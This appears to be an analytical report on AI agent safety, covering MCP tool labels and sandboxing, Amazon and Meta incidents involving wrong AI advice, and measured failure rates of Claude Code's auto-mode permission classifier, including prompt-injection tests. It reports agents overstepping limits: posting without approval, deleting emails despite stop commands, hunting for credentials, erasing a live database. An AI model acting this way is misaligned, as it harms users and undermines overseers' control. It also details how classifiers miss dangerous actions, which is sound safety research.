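A check also becomes outdated when a developer changes the server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the registry's short texts about servers for 89 days. Three quarters of the entries never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for about 60% of all changes. These texts are separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the code can change while both stay the same. A company would therefore do better to repeat the check with every new version than on a fixed schedule.

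The server's developer is in the best position to prevent an inconsistency, because they have the code, know when it changes and can run a checker before each release. A company that only uses the server would have to read someone else's code to do the same work.

### Machine-readable labels

MCP's labels for read-only and destructive tools would in principle remove the ambiguity of ordinary language. Afsar found that 58.8% of the tools in the random sample had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had labels on all of them and 122 had labels on none. This suggests that developers decide whether to use labels once for a whole server, perhaps by choosing a template, so better templates could quickly raise the share of labelled tools.

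The sample covered only servers that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. In a small, hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no labels, so a study of popular servers would understate the problem.

A false read-only label is a bigger problem than a missing label because it can let a call that deletes something run without the user's approval. Out of 30 tools, about 18 would lack labels on average, and the user would have to approve many harmless calls because MCP treats unlabelled tools as potentially destructive by default.

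Afsar counted labels but did not test whether they were true. Testing them should be easier than checking descriptions, because whether a tool changes anything is a narrower question than whether a description is fair. Until someone does this on a large sample, labels are useful for reducing prompts from servers that a company already trusts, but offer little protection against other servers.

### Confining a tool to its declared behaviour

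Confinement limits what a tool can do, so a wrong description does less damage. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at Brown University that combines code analysis with small sandboxes inside each tool.

Before release, the developer runs an analysis that lists every kind of effect the tool could have, such as writing files or using the network. The developer then wraps each operation in a sandbox that accepts restrictions from outside. The analysis also verifies that no operation bypasses its sandbox. When the model calls the tool, the user's program compares the list of effects with a policy and either refuses the call or sends restrictions specific to that call, such as allowing writes only inside the project folder.

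The policy can change with the task, unlike the settings of an ordinary sandbox. The researchers give the example of a file-writing tool that also reports each file's size to a statistics service, though its description doesn't mention this. The policy could allow these reports for an open-source project and block them for confidential code.

They tested the prototype on three scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent published a project that included a settings file, and in the harmful version the file contained a secret key. The researchers replayed recorded sessions with four levels of protection:

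| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers tested the method on six cases they designed themselves, which shows that it can work but doesn't establish its miss rate. They also supplied the correct policy for each case. In practice, someone would have to write the policy or a language model would have to derive it from the request, which brings back the difficulty of inferring what the user wants.

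Developers also have to change their tools to use the method. The prototype works for servers written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make code easier to analyse. Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, the languages of the servers examined by Afsar and by Shi and colleagues. For a remote server, customers would need further technology to prove that the server runs the analysed code.

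A company can already use a simpler form of confinement on servers it runs itself. It could run the file-search tool in a sandbox with read-only access to one folder and no network connection. The tool then couldn't delete a file, change the folder's permissions, search the cloud or upload the search term, whatever its description claimed. A vague or exaggerated description could still lead the model to the wrong tool, but that would mostly waste time.

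This works because searching needs few permissions. But the tool for the MAX exchange has to reach the network and place orders, and a sandbox that allows this can't check whether the user approved a particular order. Only a confirmation step outside the tool could replace the one missing from its code.

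## Amazon and Meta, March 2026: engineers who followed an assistant's wrong advice

Sandboxes and narrow permissions limit what an assistant can do with its tools, but they don't stop people from acting on its wrong advice. In March 2026, engineers at Amazon and at Meta followed inaccurate advice from internal AI tools and caused incidents at both companies. Amazon traced the bad advice to an outdated internal wiki. Meta hasn't explained why its agent's answer was wrong.

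### Amazon: one incident among several

Amazon's retail website and app had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Business Insider described two incidents from internal documents, and NDTV relayed the details:

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account information |
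| Reported damage | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | 6.3 million lost orders |
| Reported cause | Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed | Someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process |

The outage on 5 March lasted six hours. At the time, Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*.

Amazon said publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in this case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company didn't give the date. The 2 March incident fits best because it is the one in which internal documents reportedly named Q, but this is an inference.

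No published account of the documents attributes the six-hour outage to the wiki. Roytburg's headline suggests that link by saying the website crashed from the advice, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the outage and the advice together before listing lost orders as "the result". The estimate of harm depends heavily on whether the wiki caused that outage. If the wiki incident was the one on 2 March, it accounts for under 2% of the 6.42 million orders lost in the two incidents.

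### The deleted reference to AI-assisted changes

On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg says the Financial Times saw both versions, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC with reporting the deletion.

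Amazon's statement and the original document conflict less than the coverage suggests. The statement covers a few outages in one week, while the document described a trend since the third quarter of 2025. Amazon also says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. A change that an engineer makes by hand on an assistant's advice is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code, so the wiki incident fits both descriptions.

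An editor may have deleted the claim because the evidence didn't support it, or because it embarrassed the company. Amazon says the Financial Times later corrected some of its initial assertions, which is a reason for caution about the first reports. But Amazon hasn't published figures on the earlier incidents, so outsiders can't check whether there was a trend involving AI.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because its own account includes an AI tool's inaccurate advice. The company seems to argue that the engineer made the error and that its systems let the error spread too far. Both may be true, and an engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake. But that engineer might also have noticed the page's age, which the assistant's answer may have hidden.

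The word "inferred" does not show how the tool arrived at the wrong advice. The tool may have accurately repeated a wiki instruction that was once correct, or it may have combined old facts into advice that nobody had ever written down. A better model would not necessarily have helped, because even a perfect reading of an outdated instruction produces wrong advice. Wharton's commentary, however, assumes that the tool misinterpreted the wiki and attributes this to language models' lack of understanding.

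### Meta: an answer on an internal forum

According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal communications and an incident report, a Meta software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then acted on the advice, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data that they weren't authorised to see.

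Meta classified the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The company told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled", according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that a source told The Information there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making the data public. The lack of such evidence does not show that nobody looked at the data.

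Meta's fullest statement appears in a report by The Verge, archived in the AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

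Accounts differ on whether anyone asked the agent to post. The Verge reports that the agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer who requested the analysis, though it is unclear whether that engineer planned to post it later. *AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, says an engineer asked the agent for help through the forum and received guidance. It does not mention an unauthorised post. The Information's version is better supported because its reporter had seen the incident report.

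The second disagreement is about what exposed the data. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, the post itself opened access, and engineers who came across it could see far more than they should. Meta's statement contradicts this, as do Engadget's and The Decoder's summaries of The Information's report, in which an employee opened the systems by following the advice. If ComplexDiscovery's version were correct, the agent would have leaked the data itself, and limiting its access to data would be the obvious remedy. But the version in which an employee opened the systems is better supported, and in that case those limits would not have helped.

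Even that version is incomplete, because Meta's internal report, according to Engadget, mentioned other, unspecified issues that led to the breach. One employee's change may have exposed the data only because another setting was already wrong. Clayton's remark that other checks would have prevented the incident puts the responsibility on one engineer, but Meta hasn't disclosed what the other issues were or who caused them.

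### Why limits on the agent's permissions did not apply

Access controls check the account that sends a command. In both incidents, an engineer changed the affected system with their own permissions, so the AI tool didn't need permission to change it. Amazon's tool needed permission to read the wiki and produce an answer, and Meta's agent also needed permission to post on the forum. Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that Meta's agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

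In a separate incident a few weeks earlier, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent, an open-source assistant, to an email inbox and told it to suggest deletions without carrying them out. It deleted more than 200 messages and continued despite commands to stop. According to ComplexDiscovery, the agent lost the instruction to only suggest deletions when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. The messages would have survived if the agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, but the same restriction would have made no difference to the engineer who followed the forum post.

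ComplexDiscovery calls the March incident a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses permissions that its user lacks. This doesn't fit Meta's account, because the engineer who made the change already had the necessary permissions. Bonner attributes the incident to "misconfiguration and over-permissioning" and mainly recommends restrictions on agents, such as separate identities and approval for risky actions. A restriction on posting could have kept the answer off the forum, but the engineer who asked for the answer would still have had the wrong advice and could have passed it on.

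Approval prompts for an agent's own commands, such as those in Claude Code, would not have appeared either, because the agent sent no dangerous command. The engineers made the changes themselves and presumably considered them ordinary work.

These incidents are also easy to miss when a company measures its residual risk from logs of tool calls. The assistant's log would contain a harmless search and text answer, and the affected system's log would contain a change made by an authorised employee. A company that counted only its assistants' dangerous calls would record none in either case. To connect the two logs, an investigator would have to ask the engineer where the idea came from or find the conversation.

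Outsiders can't calculate a rate either, because neither company has said how often its engineers follow an assistant's advice on live systems.

### Stale data at Amazon, an unreviewed answer at Meta

At Amazon, the earliest known fault was that nobody updated a wiki page after a system or procedure changed. The page's owner could have corrected it before anyone asked the question, and the team that built the AI tool could have made the tool show how old the page was.

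At Meta, the agent posted its wrong answer to the forum before the engineer who had requested it could review it, which removed a chance to catch the error. The Verge points out that a person might have done further testing before sharing such an answer. No source attributes the error to an outdated document. The agent may have misread a good document, used a bad one, or answered without looking anything up.

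Clayton said that at Meta, a disclaimer in the footer identified the author as a bot, and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. The disclaimer didn't prevent the incident, perhaps because it applied equally to every answer from the agent. A label on all AI-generated text doesn't show readers which sentences to check, and people who have received many correct answers under the same label will probably stop paying attention to it.

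### How retrieval handles poor documents

An assistant that answers from company documents usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question. It then gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar to those of the question, often using this measure:

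similarity(q, p) = q · p / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and p is the embedding of a passage. The formula measures how closely their subjects match. It doesn't account for the passage's date or whether anyone has verified it, so an instruction from 2022 can score higher than its replacement from 2026. This is especially likely if the person asking uses an old name for a system, because the outdated page uses it too.

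A person who opens a wiki page may see the date of its last edit, a banner warning that it is obsolete, or a colleague's comment that a step no longer works. Splitting the page into passages can remove all of this. Unless developers attach the dates and warnings to each passage, the model receives current and abandoned procedures as similar pieces of text.

Different defects in the documents affect the answer in different ways:

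| Defect | Example on a company wiki | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A page describes how to restart a payment service that engineers have since rebuilt | The assistant recommends steps that no longer work or now cause damage |
| Contradictory | Two teams give different time limits for the same service | The assistant picks one without mentioning the other, or mixes instructions that don't belong together |
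| Duplicated | Three onboarding guides contain copies of an old instruction | The copies crowd out the current instruction and make the old one seem well supported |
| Wrongly labelled | A page about the test system has the label "production" | A search limited to production pages returns the wrong procedure |

Copies of an outdated instruction can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose the software gives the model the five most similar passages. Four contain the old instruction, one from the original page and three from guides that copied it, and the fifth contains the new instruction. If the software returned only four passages, the new instruction might not reach the model at all. Correcting the original page would leave the three copies in place.

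A filter that admits only pages marked "approved" is a useful safeguard, but it can cause errors when a mark is wrong. For example, if a page approved in 2023 is now obsolete and nobody has removed its mark, the filter still admits it and may exclude a newer page that is waiting for approval.

Poor information can also mislead an agent that acts by itself. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation misidentified which parts of the system were real and which were safe to delete, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. Narrower permissions could have prevented this deletion because the agent carried it out itself.

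### Experiments with outdated and conflicting documents

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle outdated documents. It compared older and newer versions of texts to build a large set of questions about facts that had changed, then gave models outdated passages alongside current ones. The outdated passages made the models' answers substantially less accurate, and could mislead the models even when the correct passage was available. Adding the right document to a wiki is therefore not enough if the old one stays there.

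*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) examined several defects at once with a test of 500 questions. The questions contained ambiguous names, so they could have more than one correct answer. The models received documents supporting the correct answers, documents with false answers, and irrelevant documents. The number of documents supporting each answer varied, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the most frequent answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in December 2024, scored 32.6% on a measure that required all the correct answers and none of the false ones.

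That figure doesn't mean two thirds of a company assistant's advice is wrong, because incomplete answers also counted as failures, the researchers deliberately chose difficult combinations of documents, and current models are much stronger than Llama 3.3. But a stronger model helps only if the documents indicate which one is right. If two undated pages give different commands for the same service, the model can't tell from the text which command the service now accepts.

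The researchers also tried a method in which separate copies of a model each read one document, debate over several rounds and pass their answers to another copy, which combines them. On an existing test with misleading documents, this improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points over standard retrieval methods. With this method, no copy of the model reads four repeats of an old instruction as a single block of evidence, but each question needs many more model calls. For an engineer about to change a live system, the extra calls and a short wait would be easy to justify.

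### What the remedies would cost

Giving every document an owner addresses the fault at Amazon most directly, because someone then has the job of updating the document when the system changes. If a company has 20,000 wiki pages and each takes ten minutes a year to check, owners would spend about 3,300 hours a year on checks, or roughly two full-time jobs. Checking most of these pages isn't worth the time. Checking only the 1,000 pages with instructions for live systems, every three months, would take about 670 hours a year and cover the pages most likely to cause an outage. The company also has to reassign pages when owners leave or change teams.

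An expiry date makes the owner's check harder to forget. When the date passes, the search software stops giving the page to the assistant until someone confirms it. If a page expires after 180 days and the system it describes changes at a random point in that period, the outdated version remains in use for 90 days on average. A shorter period reduces this delay but requires more checks. Owners who receive too many reminders may confirm pages without reading them, which gives outdated pages a new date.

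Expiry can also leave a service with no current page. The assistant should then tell the engineer that it found no current instructions. If it answers from its general training instead, its advice could be worse than the expired page's.

Showing sources and dates takes less work. The assistant could put the page's title, its owner and the date of the last check next to each recommendation. Developers would do some work once, and readers would spend a few seconds each time. Wharton recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources, but agents can do this only if the documents carry reliable dates. The date of the last edit isn't reliable, because correcting a spelling mistake makes an old page look new. The date on which someone last confirmed the content would be much more useful.

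A dated citation could well have helped Amazon's engineer, who might have noticed that the page was old. It is less certain that one would have helped at Meta, because the source of the agent's answer isn't public. If the agent used no document, a missing citation would at least have been a more specific warning than a footer.

A second reviewer can catch bad advice from any source. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that Amazon introduced the reset for about 335 critical retail systems. According to NDTV's summary of the internal documents, two people must review each change, engineers must record it in an approval tool, and automated checks test it against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction".

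Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also denies that junior engineers need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, a claim that Wharton's commentary repeats. The reports of the reset are compatible with these denials if the reset's rules apply to every change on the 335 systems, with or without AI. Applying the rules to every change makes more sense than limiting them to AI-assisted changes, because a reviewer often can't tell whether an engineer's idea came from an assistant.

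The time needed for the additional reviews depends on the number of changes, which Amazon hasn't published. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each additional review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 840 hours a week, the working time of 21 engineers. That may be reasonable for systems whose failure can lose millions of orders, but requiring the additional review for every internal tool would be excessive.

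A reviewer who checks the engineer's plan against the same outdated wiki, or asks the same assistant, will probably approve it. Nolan quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer saying that people had become so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code "altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have brought down the company's database. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the live system's current settings or a trial of the change in a test environment.

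Amazon has also appealed to engineers' judgement. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised role guideline that puts the outcome of the work above the choice of tools. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, employees should also recognise when AI doesn't help. This approach requires almost no resources and may reduce the pressure to use AI for its own sake. But engineers can judge only what they can see, and a fluent answer drawn from an old page may look the same as one from a new page.

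Amazon said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a "broader impact than it should have". Even if nobody spots the bad advice, engineers can limit the damage by releasing a change to a small share of customers first and stopping if errors rise. If the change behind the 120,000 lost orders had reached only 1% of customers before someone stopped it, the loss might have been around 1,200 orders. This method slows releases and works better for some changes than others. At Meta, for example, showing the data to only 1% of staff would still have exposed it to people without authorisation.

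## Claude Code, 2026: how many dangerous actions people and automated checks miss

At Amazon and Meta, engineers read an assistant's advice and made the changes themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands itself on the developer's computer, and either the developer or an automated check decides whether to allow them. Researchers have measured how many dangerous actions developers and the automated check each miss.

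In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, while the automated check let through 11% of the same commands. But in an independent test on vaguely worded administration tasks, the check missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of those actions were probably dangerous only under rules that nobody had given the check.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

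In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A developer may get hundreds of these prompts a day and eventually stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

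Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. People had similar habits before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026)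 cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar and few paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation.

More approval prompts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent. One sends the reviewer five requests, which leaves time to read each of them. The other also asks about hundreds of routine actions, and a reviewer who has just approved 300 harmless ones may well approve a malicious one too.

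### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, meaning it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. Prompt injection may redirect it to an attacker's goal. The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

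At PocketOS, the agent's search for a token was overeager, and deleting the production volume may have been an honest mistake. In a very similar example from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

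A check can block an action whatever the reason behind it, but some reasons make the danger harder to recognise. Sending passwords to an unknown server looks suspicious in almost any conversation. Cancelling a job looks normal when the user has asked for that, but whether it is dangerous depends on who owns the job. Anthropic tuned its check mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

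### How auto mode checks a tool call

In auto mode, a second language model called the classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to running Claude Code with no permission checks. In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

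Some calls never reach the classifier. As Anthropic explains in its documentation, Claude Code goes through each call in this order, apart from a few exceptions:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a call, block it or require a prompt. On entering auto mode, it suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. It allows reading, and also file edits in the working directory, except in certain protected locations. Anthropic's reason for exempting these edits is that developers can review them in version control software such as git.
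3. It sends the remaining calls to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into allowing something. It also withholds the results of earlier tool calls, because these may contain injected instructions. A separate program scans the results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

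This protection also withholds information the classifier may need. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels number 4812, the classifier doesn't receive the list and can't determine whose job it was. When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions users had clearly requested.

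The classifier works in two stages. The first produces a single yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block in case of doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. In Anthropic's tests from March, the second stage removed most false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through:

| Test material | First stage alone | Both stages |
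|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 8.5% of harmless calls | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate to interrupt users less often. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks would be false alarms if dangerous calls are rare. If ten calls in 10,000 are dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones.

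After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the restriction. The agent usually finds another way to continue, so a false alarm causes little disruption. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the call.

A user can also override many blocks by specifically asking for the blocked action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Some rules, such as the one against sending out private data, apply whatever the user writes.

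### One dangerous prompt for each of 1,053 testers

For the study published in August, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous because only the text had changed.

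The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, from which the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

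People rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester got only one dangerous prompt, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Part of the drop could therefore come from differences between the testers who had seen 50 prompts and those who hadn't.

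### How little the person added to the classifier

If a company used both safeguards, a command would run only if the classifier and a person both allowed it. The classifier alone missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0%). People caught six of these, leaving 110 missed by both (10.4%).

People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. People caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, when the same rate would have caught about 16. If the cases were independent of one another, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 116 misses could come from one or two of them.

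Still, the overlap explains only a small part of the result, since the combined miss rate would have been 9.5% even if people had caught 16. Human review added little mainly because people caught few dangerous commands of any kind. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have cut the combined rate to 5.5%.

If a company has 10,000 calls a month and ten are dangerous, as in the earlier estimate of residual risk, a person alone would miss about 8.6 of the dangerous calls a month and the classifier alone would miss 1.1. Adding the person to the classifier would stop one more dangerous call about every year and a half. If every call required a prompt and each prompt took five seconds, the prompts would take almost 14 hours a month.

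The calculation also assumes that people review commands as they did in the study, where they had no automated check. Someone who knows that a classifier has already approved a command may review it even less carefully, just as the engineer at AWS may have relied on a limit that didn't exist.

### Overeager actions in real work

The 17% miss rate from March is based on 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from real work sessions, in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

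Anthropic's collection includes only overeager actions that someone noticed, which adds uncertainty because unnoticed actions may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to decide what information to give the classifier, so the classifier may do worse on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as agreement to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned.

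Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using data only from account holders who had agreed to this. A language model scored how serious the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage to production systems, such as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

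These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes serious harm overall. If the monitoring flags more minor incidents in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode falls even if the number of serious ones stays the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The comparison has an advantage over the study with testers because these users were working on real projects. It supports the conclusion that manual approval isn't especially safe in practice, but it is weak evidence for how much safer auto mode is.

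### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs tried each scenario ten times on each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

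With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike, and a model that resists the first will probably resist the others. If each scenario is counted only once, attacks could succeed in up to about 4% of scenarios of this kind. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, or to an attacker who keeps adjusting the text to the model's reactions. Trajectory Labs' attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7.

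The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted almost every attack themselves and left auto mode almost nothing to block. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The results for OpenAI's Codex better show how much an automated reviewer can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

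In a second, harder commissioned test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks in the second round. Among those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

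The day after the August announcement, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote that auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later reported a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security.

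### Independent tests on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for everyday administration work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Some requests named an exact target, while others were vague, such as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". For each request, they had a list of the targets that the agent was allowed to change.

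The requests ran on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, in isolated containers with simulated systems. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another language model compared each with the list. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Of the 142 actions that affected a forbidden target, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

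Auto mode missed some forbidden actions because they never reached the classifier. The simulated systems kept some of their records in files inside the project folder, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits to such files, which auto mode allows without review. Of these edits, 51 were forbidden and count as misses. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of 91 forbidden ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of permitted ones.

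The total also depends heavily on one task, removing stored files, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, auto mode missed 37 of 58 forbidden actions, or 64%.

Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier blocked some unauthorised restarts in production.

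In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
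| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of forbidden actions and 37% of permitted ones. With so few actions tested, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the test gives no clear evidence that the classifier could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. For example, a request to remove old files for a range of tickets didn't specify that it covered only the user's own files, so nothing in the classifier's input indicated that a colleague's files were off limits.

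### Why the miss rates differ

The published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from zero to 81%:

| Evidence | What counted as dangerous | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
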